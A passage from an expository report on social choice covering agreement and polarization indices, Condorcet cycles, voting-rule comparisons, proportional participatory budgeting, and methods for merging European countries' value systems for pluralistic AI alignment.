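Approval ballots need different indices, because people may approve few options or many. Two members who each approve only a few options, with none in common, still agree in rejecting most of the list. In *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026) therefore use the correlation between ballots, which is 1 for identical ballots, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Agreement is the average correlation over all pairs of members. Polarization is how much agreement rises when they sort the members into the two most like-minded groups they can find. Diversity is the disagreement that remains, on average, when they sort the members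 into one to five groups.

They tested the indices on artificial votes with 60 members and 60 options:

| Votes | Agreement by simple counting | Agreement by correlation | Diversity | Polarization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two camps with separate lists | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Four camps with separate lists | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| A coin toss for every option | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
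| Each member approves one option that nobody else does | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Simple counting gives almost perfect agreement in the last row, even though no two members approve the same thing. The correlation index corrects this. The polarization index measures division into two camps, so a group split into four equally hostile camps scores only 0.33, a limitation that matters for multicultural groups.

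Most of the real votes examined had very low polarization and more diversity than agreement. Nearly all the participatory budgeting votes fit this pattern, though this may be partly because many cities let residents approve only a few projects. French presidential elections were relatively polarized.

### How much of the difference lies between countries?

The score of 44.07 for five countries uses only majority answers, so it leaves out disagreement within each country. It can also exaggerate or hide differences between countries. If 51% of people in one country say yes to a question and 49% do in another, the majority answers are opposites, yet two people from different countries would disagree barely more often than two people from the same country. If the shares are 51% and 99%, the two countries look identical because their majority answers are the same.

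Wightman and colleagues offer some evidence on how much a person's country indicates about their views. They used the latest wave of the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel, and scored how closely each person's answers matched those of ten AI models. Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. Fifteen personal characteristics, including education, income and religion, together explained a similar share or less. Country and characteristics combined never explained more than 42.8%, so most of the variation between people remained unexplained.

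When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country roughly the same mix of people, the gaps between countries hardly shrank, so the makeup of each country's population does not fully explain the national differences.

These percentages concern people's closeness to AI models rather than their values, and two people can be equally close to a model but disagree with each other. The results also depend on the questions. For most of the models, country explained much less on Schwartz's 21 portraits alone than on the full set of questions, which also covered subjects such as climate change and gay rights. A country's politics and media may shape opinions on public issues more than they shape basic priorities.

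Fischer and Schwartz, who studied value priorities directly, argue that these vary much more within countries than between them. Wightman and colleagues also cite a reply by Patricia Greenfield (2014), who holds that values vary this way because people adapt them to local social conditions. If so, culture may still matter a great deal, but countries are too large a unit for measuring it.

Suppose country accounts for 10% of the variation in how much people value tradition. The typical gap between two people from different countries is then only about 5% larger than the gap between two people from the same country. (The average squared gap is proportional to 100 in the first case and 90 in the second, and √(100/90) is about 1.05.) Five national averages could still differ clearly, because averaging removes the 90% of the variation that lies within countries. Treating each country as one voter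 would therefore show how five hypothetical typical citizens might vote, but not how often five actual people from those countries would disagree.

### How often do random ballots produce a cycle?

In *Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group*, Hashemi and Endriss tested whether more diverse groups have more trouble with majority voting, as seems natural. They used three kinds of measure: the number of distinct views in the group, the distances between members' views, and the distances of those views from a compromise ranking. In their experiments, undesirable voting results became more likely as diversity rose.

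In the smallest case, three members can each rank three options in six ways, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of ballots. For a cycle to occur, each option must come first, second and third once, as in the earlier example of the festival, cameras and jobs. Only two sets of three rankings do this, one for each direction of the cycle, and the members can divide up each set in six ways. So 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

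With random ballots and a very large number of members, the figure rises to about 8.8%. If the three head-to-head contests were independent coin tosses, it would be 25%, because two of the eight possible combinations of results are cycles. But the contests are linked, since anyone who prefers the festival to cameras and cameras to jobs also prefers the festival to jobs. With this link, the exact limit is 1/4 − (3/(2π)) × arcsin(1/3).

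*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) proves that cycles become more likely when all the contests are nearly tied. With three options, the chance of a cycle then rises to 25%. More options also make cycles more likely. Hashemi and Endriss put the chance that no option beats all the others at around 25% for five options and many voters, without requiring close contests.

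These numbers assume that every member is equally likely to submit any ranking, which is not true of any real society. Another approach treats every possible division of the members among the six rankings of three options as equally likely, which allows for large blocs. With many members, the chance of a cycle is then 1/16, or 6.25%, according to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012).

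### Which disagreements lead to cycles?

Majority voting gives even a sharply polarized group a clear ranking, with no cycles, if the group consists of two opposed camps of unequal size. If 60% of the members share one ranking and 40% share the reverse, the larger camp wins every head-to-head vote, so its ranking becomes the group's. If the camps are equal, every vote is a tie.

Gehrlein, Lepelley and Moyouwou (2014), in *Voters’ preference diversity, concepts of agreement and Condorcet’s paradox*, report how the chance of a Condorcet winner depends on the number of different rankings held by members of a large group choosing among three options. They assume that every division of the members among those rankings is equally likely.

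| Different rankings present | Chance of a Condorcet winner |
| --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 97.5% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 5 or 6 | 93.75% |

Diversity in this sense makes cycles more likely, but the effect is small and stops growing at five rankings. The effect is less regular when diversity is measured by the sizes of the blocs. As long as more than half the members share one ranking, that ranking's first choice beats every other option. As the share of members outside the largest bloc rises beyond half, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls to about 89%, then rises to about 94% as the blocs approach equal size. A more even spread of opinion can therefore make a cycle less likely.

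A better predictor is how close the group comes to seeing the options along a single line. With three options, preferences are single-peaked if nobody ranks some particular option last. Gehrlein and colleagues therefore find the option that the fewest members rank last, and use the share who rank it last to measure how far the group is from being single-peaked. When the share is zero, a Condorcet winner is certain. As the share rises towards a third, its maximum, the chance of one falls steadily to 75%. This drop is much larger than the one from adding more rankings.

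These results fit a distinction the philosopher Christian List makes between two kinds of agreement. People agree on substance if they want the same thing, but they can also agree on what the disagreement is about, for instance by all placing the options on a line from traditional to modern. The second kind prevents cycles, and two cultures can have it while wanting opposite things. Gehrlein and colleagues describe an experiment by List and others in which groups discussed 13 cases. Discussion slightly reduced agreement on substance but brought the members' rankings closer to being single-peaked, especially on issues that mattered less to them personally.

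### Cycles in real votes

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in nearly 2,000 real elections and a large collection of online polls:

| Votes | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scotland, local council elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia, state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
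| Online polls | 22,309 | about 5,900 (26%) |

The American elections had five candidates on average. With five candidates and random ballots, about a quarter of elections would have no Condorcet winner, but only two of these elections had none. One was a 2021 contest for the Minneapolis city council, with roughly 10,000 voters. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, Arab would have beaten every other candidate. The other was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, where the smallest margin in the cycle was 46 votes, although another was 557.

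These elections are not a good test for a culturally mixed group choosing among a festival, cameras, jobs and green energy, because candidates often line up from left to right, but public projects may not.

The online polls may be closer to that situation, since they cover all kinds of choices by small groups. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. But exact ties are common in groups of this size, and a tie can prevent any option from beating all the others even when there is no cycle. The 26% is therefore an upper limit on how often a cycle left these polls without a Condorcet winner, and the true figure could be much lower.

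## When does the voting rule matter more than who votes?

If all members of a group rank the candidates the same way, almost any sensible voting rule gives the same result, and only a change of members could alter it. In a divided group, the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of members. Most real elections have a Condorcet winner, a candidate who would beat each of the others head-to-head, but several common voting rules can elect someone else.

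### Nine voters and three winners

Suppose nine voters from three cultural blocs must choose between heritage (H), safety (S) and environment (E):

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | H | S | E |
| 3 | E | S | H |
| 2 | S | E | H |

Plurality elects the option with the most first choices, so H wins with four. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices, moves those ballots to their next choice, and repeats this until one option has a majority. It removes S first, both of S's ballots move to E, and E beats H five to four. The Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, gives S 11 points and H and E 8 each. S is also the Condorcet winner, since head to head it beats H five to four and E six to three.

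Approval voting can elect any of the three options from these same rankings, depending on how readily each bloc approves its second choice. If everyone approves their top two options, S wins with nine approvals. If everyone approves only their first choice, H wins with four. If only the two voters in the last bloc approve a second option, E wins with five.

We can now change the members and keep the rules the same:

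| Voters in each bloc | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda count | Head-to-head majorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 3, 2 | H | E | S | S |
| 5, 2, 2 | H | H | S | H |
| 9, 0, 0 | H | H | H | H |

The rules in the table elect different candidates only because the voters disagree. If all nine voters belonged to the first bloc, every rule would elect H, though approval voting could at worst produce a tie between H and S.

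The table also shows that the composition effect depends on the rule. Replacing the original mixed group with nine members of the first bloc changes the winner under three of the rules but not under plurality. An experiment that compares mixed and uniform groups of people or AI agents voting on projects could therefore find that diversity changes the winner under one rule but not under another.

### Majority or compromise?

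In the group split five, two and two, more than half the voters rank H first, but the Borda count elects S, with 11 points to 10 for H and 6 for E. Plurality, instant runoff and head-to-head voting always elect an option that more than half the voters rank first. Under the Borda count, such an option can lose because a broadly acceptable second choice can collect more points. The same can happen under approval voting. If everyone approved their top two options, S would win with nine approvals.

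Four of the nine voters rank H last and nobody ranks S last, so S looks like a fair compromise. But S wins even though five voters prefer H to S. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much those five care about the difference, which a ranking does not record.

The majority can also respond by voting dishonestly. If two or three of its five members rank S last, H wins. If all five do, E gets their second-place points and wins by 11 points to 10, even though it is the majority's least favorite option.

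The winner can also depend on the points scale. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) tests scales with a larger gap at the top. With three options, these scales give 4, 2 and 1 points. On this scale H beats S by 24 to 22 in the second group, while S still wins in the original one. When Fox and Bruyns recounted 421 American ranked-choice elections, Borda counts rarely or never (depending on the variation) defeated a candidate with a majority of first choices. The conflict between majority and compromise may be more common in votes on public projects, where one bloc's favourite can be another's worst option.

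*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) found that the Borda count often picks winners closer to the median voter than either instant runoff or head-to-head voting does, while plurality tends to elect more extreme candidates. The choice of voting rule also matters in AI, because the usual way of training models on people's preferences works much like a Borda count.

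### How often do the rules disagree?

Different voting rules usually elect the same candidate in real elections. Fox and Bruyns cite an earlier comparison in which even the two rules that disagreed most, plurality and a version of the Borda count, produced the same winner about 76% of the time. They also cite a study of similar elections which found that instant runoff only occasionally fails to elect a Condorcet winner.

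*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) notes that with three candidates, instant runoff fails to elect a Condorcet winner exactly when that candidate has the fewest first choices, as S does in the original group of nine.

Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022 followed the same pattern. Mary Peltola had 75,756 first choices, Sarah Palin 59,010 and Nick Begich 53,834. Instant runoff eliminated Begich, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,244 votes to 86,175. But on the ballots that Fox and Bruyns list, Begich would have beaten Peltola head to head by 87,989 to 79,434, and Palin by a much wider margin. He would also have won under the Borda count.

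Peltola could even have lost the seat by gaining support. If 6,000 people who had ranked only Palin had ranked Peltola above her, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola in the final round.

### Sharing a budget in proportion

A budget that pays for several projects can give each bloc something, but the usual voting rule may leave a minority bloc with nothing. Suppose ten residents have €300,000, enough for five projects at €60,000 each. Six residents approve projects A1 to A5, and the other four approve B1 to B5. Most cities fund projects in order of votes until the money runs out. Under that rule, all five A projects are funded and no B projects are, the same result as if all ten residents belonged to the A bloc.

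Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, in *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, propose first dividing the budget equally among the voters. Each resident gets €30,000, which can pay only for projects they approved. If supporters split each project's cost equally, an A project would cost its six supporters €10,000 each, and a B project would cost its four supporters €15,000 each. The method funds the project with the lowest payment per supporter, charges its supporters and repeats the calculation. After three A projects, the A bloc has no money left, and the B bloc's €120,000 pays for two B projects.

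When projects differ in cost, this version of the method very strongly favours the cheap ones. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) mentions a district of Paris where a €560,000 sports refurbishment got 775 votes and a €3,000 board game project at a school got 670. The board game project got about 160 times as many votes per euro. A common alternative funds the affordable project with the most votes, counting only supporters who still have money. A supporter who can afford only half of what the others pay counts as half a vote.

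*Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, a guide for cities, applies this version to 11 voters with €1,100:

| Project | Cost | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bike path | €700 | 7 |
| Outdoor gym | €400 | 6 |
| Park | €250 | 5 |
| Playground | €200 | 4 |
| Children's library | €100 | 3 |

The standard count funds the bike path and the gym, which appeal to nearly the same people. Equal Shares funds the bike path, which uses up its seven supporters' money, and then the playground and the library. If one voter supported the gym instead of the bike path, the standard count would still fund the same two projects, but Equal Shares would fund the gym, the park and the playground. In a group this small, a proportional rule can make the result more sensitive to a single voter.

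Equal Shares can also leave much of the budget unspent, because it never charges people for projects they did not approve. In *Participatory Budgeting*, Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023) recounted votes from seven Polish cities as if each had held one citywide vote, and found that the basic method would have spent only 32% of the money on average. The usual remedy is to raise everyone's share a little at a time and rerun the count, stopping before the winning projects cost more than the real budget. This increased spending to 98%.

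### What proportionality guarantees

The method is based on proportional representation. If a group makes up 30% of the voters and agrees on what it wants, it should control at least 30% of the budget. The standard count can give such a group the whole budget or none of it. Peters and colleagues describe an imaginary city with four districts, the largest of which has 30% of the population. If residents vote only for local projects, that district gets the whole budget under the standard count.

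A condition called extended justified representation states this principle precisely. If all the voters in a group approve a set of projects and could buy the set with their share of the budget, at least one of them must approve at least as many winning projects as the set contains. In the example with ten residents, the four B residents are entitled to €120,000, enough for two B projects, so at least one of them must approve at least two winning projects. Funding five A projects would violate the condition. The guarantee covers only one member because no rule can always give this much to every member. Equal Shares meets the condition for approval ballots and comes within one project of meeting it for score ballots.

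The guarantee depends on agreement within the group. Suppose the four B residents each approve a different B project and nothing else. None of them can pay €60,000 alone, so the basic method funds three A projects and stops. If the city then raises everyone's share to €50,000, the A residents can afford all five of their projects, and each B resident is still €10,000 short. A cultural minority that disagrees about its own priorities can therefore end up with nothing even under a proportional rule. Newer guarantees do not require such cohesive groups, and *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends them from approval ballots to score ballots.

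### What happened when cities changed the rule

The Polish municipality of Wieliczka became the first to use Equal Shares in April 2023, for a million złoty of environmental projects. The Swiss city of Aarau used it later that year to divide 50,000 francs. Researchers have recounted the ballots from both places under the standard method, and have also recounted ordinary Warsaw votes under Equal Shares:

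| Vote | Measure | Standard count | Equal Shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wieliczka, 2023 | Voters with none of their projects funded | 28% | 18% |
| Warsaw, 2017–2023, as one citywide vote | Voters with none of their projects funded | 16% | 6% |
| Aarau, 2023 | Projects funded, out of 33 | 7 | 17 |
| Bielany district, Warsaw, 2020 | Spending on education, which received 33% of the vote | 5% | 26% |

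In Wieliczka, the standard count would have left the south of the municipality without any projects, according to *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), an analysis by a team that included the inventors of Equal Shares. Half the voters there supported only one project, which made it hard to fund anything they wanted under Equal Shares. In response, the town of Świecie required at least three votes per person, according to the results page *Świecie 2023*, and funded 17 of its 22 projects.

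Aarau gave up its third and sixth most popular projects, which were expensive, and funded 12 cheaper ones instead (Pournaras, 2025, *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*). *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) reports that every district received some money, which would not have happened under the standard count. In surveys before and after the vote, the number of people who preferred the new method rose by 26%, and the number who found it fairer rose by 44%. But 3,593 people answered the first survey and only 808 the second, so those who disliked the process may have dropped out.

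Recounts assume that people would have proposed the same projects and voted the same way under either rule. Aarau's residents knew the rule in advance, and the average proposal took up a 48% smaller share of the budget than a typical proposal under the standard method. Part of the rule's effect may therefore occur before anyone votes.

Proportionality has drawbacks. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) finds that Equal Shares is likely to drop some of the four most popular projects, and Pournaras reports that infrastructure loses out to welfare, education and culture. In the example with ten residents, funding five A projects gives six people five projects each that they approve of, a total of 30, while funding three A and two B projects gives a total of 26. The loss in real votes also seems modest. In *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*,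 Nelissen (2023) recounted 35 votes and found that Equal Shares was fairer on every measure, with a small loss in total satisfaction. In the Polish recounts, the average amount spent on projects a voter supported fell by at most 13%.

### The same opinions on a different ballot

The form of the ballot can change the result even if nobody's opinion changes. Faliszewski and colleagues recounted votes from four Polish cities where residents had given points to projects, treating any project a voter gave points to as approved by that voter. Only about 40% of the money stayed with the same projects under the standard count in a single citywide vote, compared with between 78% and 87% under Equal Shares.

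Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, reached a similar conclusion from an experiment with 1,800 participants. The standard count was highly sensitive to ballot type and turnout, while Equal Shares gave stable results even when most people did not vote. So in a large group, a proportional rule seems to reduce the influence of both ballot design and turnout, despite its sensitivity in the example with 11 voters. That stability probably depends on the voters being representative of the population. If a whole cultural bloc did not vote, a proportional rule would give its share of the money to everybody else.

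### When the same people always lose

Majority rule treats all voters alike, satisfies more people than it disappoints on any yes-or-no question, and produces decisions that are easy to explain. The losers can also hope to win next time if majorities change from one issue to the next, but a cultural minority may lose every time. If the ten residents fund one project a year by majority vote, the six A residents win every year. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a university department that votes each year on whom to hire, where a minority of the staff may have very little influence on any appointment.

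*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) studies rules that give more influence to people who lost earlier decisions. One such rule adapts a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in the 1890s. Each voter has an imaginary bank account that grows at a steady rate, and an option wins when its supporters can afford it. Suppose every account grows by €1,000 a day on an imaginary clock, and each project costs €60,000. The A residents can pay for a project on day 10, the B residents on day 15, and the A residents again on day 20. On day 30 both groups can afford another. So A gets three of the first five annual decisions and B gets two, the same split that Equal Shares gives when the group chooses all five at once.

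A simpler protection is to set aside a share of power in advance. Slovenia's parliament has two members who represent the Italian and Hungarian minorities, elected by Borda count. The reserved seats protect these minorities more than the Borda count does, though two members can still lose every vote. Reserving shares also requires someone to decide which groups qualify, and it can prevent people from supporting projects across group lines. Warsaw divides its budget between district projects and citywide ones. As a result, in 2021 new plants for Modlińska Street lost while a new pavement for the same street won, although the plants cost less and had six times as many votes. Equal Shares avoids this problem because it identifies groups from the ballots, without needing data on anyone's culture.

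Proportional rules work less well when one group objects to what another wants. Equal Shares accepts only scores of zero or more, so a resident who finds B1 offensive and one who is indifferent to it both score it zero. Rules that share out decisions over time have a related weakness if they count all decisions equally. A minority that loses the vote on religious holidays might get to choose the street lamps in return, even though the holidays matter more to it.

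Still, when a minority is permanent and the budget can be divided, the case for a proportional rule seems much stronger than the case for majority rule. In the example, the A residents give up two of their five projects, and the B residents get two instead of none. A decision about an official language or a ban on alcohol cannot be divided. The most a minority can hope for may then be a compromise like S, which beat the majority's favourite under the Borda count. A compromise can win only if somebody has put it on the ballot.

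## What happens when the values of whole countries are merged?

When a group merges its members' values, the result can be a compromise that no member proposed, but it depends heavily on the formula. From the same survey of 34 European countries, an analyst can conclude that Europe puts religiosity before permissiveness, or the reverse, by changing one exponent in the formula or the weight given to each country.

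### Median, mean or midpoint

The method of Lera-Leri and colleagues merges the countries' value systems, meaning their weights on values and their scores for how far each act serves each value. The analyst looks for one set of weights and one set of scores that are as close as possible to those of all the countries. For any single number in them, the consensus is the x that minimises

(sum of wᵢ × |xᵢ − x|ᵖ)^(1/p)

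Here xᵢ is country i's number, wᵢ is its weight, and p is an exponent of 1 or more that the analyst chooses. A larger p puts more emphasis on large gaps. If two countries have equal weight and one is twice as far from the consensus as the other, its gap adds twice as much to the sum when p is 1, four times as much when p is 2, and 1,024 times as much when p is 10.

We can try this on five countries, whose weights on religiosity are 0.24 for Denmark, 0.36 for Germany, 0.40 for Spain, 0.66 for Italy and 0.94 for Georgia. Each country's weights on religiosity and permissiveness add up to 1, so religiosity outweighs permissiveness when its weight is above 0.5.

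| Exponent | Consensus | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 1 | Median | 0.40 | Moving up from 0.40 brings the consensus closer to two countries but further from three |
| p = 2 | Mean | 0.52 | The mean minimises the sum of squared gaps |
| p = ∞ | Midpoint of the extremes | 0.59 | Only the largest gap counts, so the best place is halfway between Denmark and Georgia |

Permissiveness ranks first with the median, and religiosity ranks first with the other two. If every country prefers numbers closer to its own, the median would also beat any other number in a majority vote, like the 40 cameras in the earlier example.

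### Religiosity and permissiveness in 34 countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues took their numbers from the European Values Study. A country's weight on religiosity is the share of its people who consider religion important (0.40 for Spain), and its weight on permissiveness is the remaining share. The two acts are divorce and parenthood by same-sex couples. An act's score for religiosity is the average opinion of it among religious people, and its score for permissiveness is the average among everyone else.

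The survey did not ask anyone to choose between religion and permissiveness, and a person can value both. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the study, presents the case only as an illustration of the method. The case is still useful because it includes the figures for all 34 countries, so readers can see where each result comes from.

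| Exponent | Weight on religiosity, countries count equally | Weight on religiosity, countries count by population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, permissiveness comes first for exponents of 1 and 2, and religiosity comes first for exponents of 3 and above. Germany, France and Britain are large and not very religious, so they lower the consensus on religiosity until the exponent is high enough for the most religious countries to outweigh them.

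When countries count equally, religiosity comes first in every row, but its place in the first row is arbitrary. Seventeen countries are above 0.5 and seventeen below, and the closest on either side are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51. Any number between those two minimises the total gap. The algorithm returned 0.504, but 0.49 would have been just as good and would have put permissiveness first.

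Each country's weight is the share of its people who consider religion important, so the mean by population, 0.495, is roughly the share of everyone in the 34 countries who does. That is close to an even split, with about 340 million people who do and 347 million who don't.

The exponent can also change the verdict on an act. Multiplying the merged weights by the merged scores, as in the example of the heritage festival and the cameras, gives Europe's total for same-sex parenthood. When countries count by population, this total is 0.11 for an exponent of 1, −0.03 for 2 and −0.12 for ∞. An official who relied on the merged values would support same-sex parenthood if the exponent were 1 and oppose it if the exponent were 2 or ∞.

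### Is the midpoint egalitarian?

Lera-Leri and colleagues call an exponent of 1 utilitarian and an exponent of ∞ egalitarian. They chose the second name because an exponent of ∞ minimises the disagreement of the member furthest from the consensus, which they compare to John Rawls's concern for the worst-off.

The figure of 0.580 is exactly halfway between Georgia, the most religious country at 0.94, and Czechia, the least religious at 0.22. The other 32 countries have no influence on it, so the consensus would stay the same if religion became important to 90% of Germans, up from 36%. Different pairs of countries determine the other numbers. The religious score for same-sex parenthood is about halfway between Iceland's and Azerbaijan's, and the one for divorce is about halfway between Sweden's and Georgia's.

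The name does fit in one way, because at 0.580 Georgia and Czechia are both 0.36 from the consensus, whereas at 0.504 the gaps are 0.44 and 0.28 respectively. The other countries lose little, since the average gap rises only from 0.181 to 0.186. Someone who thinks a consensus should be tolerable to everyone could reasonably accept that increase.

But Rawls's worst-off are the people with the worst prospects in life, and the midpoint favours those with the most unusual opinions. A rich country with extreme views gets the same protection as a persecuted minority. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, suggest using p = ∞ when minorities need more influence, for instance so that a city funds wheelchair ramps. This helps wheelchair users only if their values are the most extreme in the city. If another group is further out in the same direction, wheelchair users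 don't affect the midpoint. "Midpoint of the extremes" seems a more accurate name than "egalitarian".

The midpoint also rewards exaggeration. If Georgia reported 1.00 instead of 0.94, the midpoint would rise by 0.03, the mean by about 0.002 and the median not at all.

In a large group, the midpoint may not reflect what people want, because for each value, somebody will probably rank it first and somebody else last. Lera-Leri and colleagues also merged the value systems of 795 residents from the Dutch consultation on energy policy. With an exponent of ∞, all five values tied for third. With an exponent of 2, cost-effectiveness came first and nature second.

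For each resident, the researchers recorded a 1 if a value was relevant to a policy and a 0 if it was not. No value was relevant to any one policy for more than half the residents, so the median was always 0. The midpoint was always 0.5, so only the mean preserved any information, such as the fact that 45% of residents linked leadership to the policy of letting the municipality take the lead.

### Who counts, and for how much?

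If every country counts equally, one Icelander has about as much influence as 250 Germans, but weighting countries by population leaves Iceland with very little influence. In 1946, the British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed, as a compromise, giving each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population.

Suppose each country holds a referendum and its delegate casts all the country's votes for the winning side. If each person independently votes for either side with equal probability, the chance that one person's vote decides a referendum among n voters is proportional to 1/√n. In a country with four times as many voters, each voter is half as likely to be decisive, so the delegate needs twice as many votes to give each voter the same influence. Germany has about 21 times Georgia's population and would get about 4.6 times as many votes.

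With the countries' 2021 populations, square-root weights give a mean of about 0.51, which puts religiosity narrowly first. But Penrose's argument does not fit this case well. When an analyst averages national figures, one person's answer in a country of n people changes that country's figure in proportion to 1/n, so weighting by population gives everyone the same influence. The coin-toss assumption is also doubtful for people who share a culture. If their opinions tend to move together, close referendums are rarer in large countries than the formula implies, and the fair weights are closer to proportional to population.

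Counting countries equally gives Catalans and Tatars no vote of their own, however distinct their values may be, because the units are states. The best argument for equal counting, that a small culture deserves protection from larger ones, is therefore weak here.

The size of the weights is only one of the decisions involved. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) identifies three choices that designers must make if an AI system is to act on the combined ethical views of society: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers cannot leave these choices to the AI system, because any procedure for making them requires first deciding who takes part. Women in the United States, for instance, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

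All three choices matter in the European case. Some definitions of Europe exclude Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia, and without them the median falls to Hungary's 0.46 and permissiveness comes first. Weighting by population counts children, though the survey reports only adults' answers. Baum points out that measuring values by asking people can give different results from watching what they do, as with an environmentalist who drives fast. Someone who tells an interviewer that religion is unimportant may still want a religious wedding.

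Baum notes that grouping voters can change who wins, as it did in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2016, but that "one individual, one vote" can let a majority tyrannise a minority. Baum concludes that the case for following society's views is weaker than it looks, which strengthens the case for building in a particular ethical view. But a designer who alone chooses that view has also decided who has standing, meaning whose views count, and has given it to one person.

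Whatever the rule, people with a stake in the result may try to change the inputs. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that they could change who belongs to the society, through fertility policy or even genocide.

### Merging values that people interpret differently

Two people may both put security first, but one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. Abia and colleagues use this example to show how a merged value system can fail to represent anybody. Security still comes first in the merged system, but the score for carrying a gun may be close to zero, which matches neither person's view.

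Merging can even reverse a unanimous decision. Suppose A cares mostly about security and thinks a wind farm would make the energy supply safer but ruin the landscape. B cares mostly about nature and thinks the wind farm would help nature but make the supply less reliable.

| | Weight on security | Weight on nature | Wind farm's score for security | Wind farm's score for nature | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
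| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Mean of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

A and B both support the wind farm, but their merged value system opposes it, which violates the Pareto principle. Mongin would not see this as a problem, because A and B agree only as a result of having different beliefs about what the wind farm will do. But it is a problem for anyone who wants the merged values to reflect the members' decisions.

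This problem is not serious in the European data. With countries weighted equally and an exponent of 2, the merged values give same-sex parenthood a total of −0.13, the same as the average of the countries' own totals. Religious and non-religious people view same-sex parenthood differently, but in most countries both groups' views are on the same side of zero.

Abia and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is to merge only the values that people interpret in similar ways. Another is to split a disputed value in two, for example into public security and private security. They also propose choosing the merged value system whose ranking of acts is closest to the members' own rankings. This should result in support for the wind farm, but they know of no existing method that does it.

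### Several agreements instead of one

A single consensus may represent nobody if people fall into distinct groups, so in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let agents form groups and reach a separate agreement in each. Every agent has a limit on how far it will concede, and two agents link if the distance between their value systems is within both limits. In each round, linked agents move towards each other, but each is also pulled back towards its original position, most strongly on the values it cares about most. A gap of a given size counts four times as much for an agent with a weight of 0.6 on a value as for one with a weight of 0.2. A link breaks if the distance between two agents grows beyond either one's limit, and new links can form. Agents that remain connected reach a common value system.

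For the European countries, the researchers set the limit at different points in the range of distances between pairs of countries:

| Limit on concessions | Number of groups | Average distance between members' weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower quartile | 11 | 0.02 |
| Median | 2 | 0.16 |
| Upper quartile | 1 | 0.33 |

The researchers picked the limits on how far each country would concede, without asking the countries. The number of groups depends on those limits, so it does not show how many cultures Europe has.

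With two groups, one consists mainly of Eastern European countries plus Italy and Portugal, and leans towards religiosity. The other is mostly Western European and leans towards permissiveness. According to the study, the first group judges both divorce and same-sex parenthood more favourably than the second. This is probably a labelling error. In 16 of the 17 countries where most people consider religion important, religious people view same-sex parenthood negatively on average, so the mostly negative set of scores almost certainly belongs to the first group. With the labels swapped, the religious score for same-sex parenthood is −0.62 in the group that leans towards religiosity and 0.11 in the other. Both groups judge divorce more favourably than same-sex parenthood, whichever labels are right.

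Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that their agreements are much closer to individual value systems than a single consensus is. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the values of smaller groups are easier to represent, and an agreement for a group of one would match that member's values exactly.

Separate agreements are useful if each group can have its own policy, as countries can with family law, or if an AI system can give different answers to different users. They help less when one decision must apply to everyone. In the Dutch consultation, the method sorted 876 residents into between 1 and 45 groups, depending on the limit. With eight groups, becoming a major energy supplier was one group's first choice and another's last. The municipality would still have to decide whether to pursue it.

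Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest finding a consensus within each community, then merging the results. The analyst would still have to decide how much each community counts, just as with Iceland and Germany. Many of the Dutch groups had only one member at the strictest limit, so counting groups equally would give some individuals as much influence as hundreds of other Dutch people combined.

### Learning the groups from people's choices

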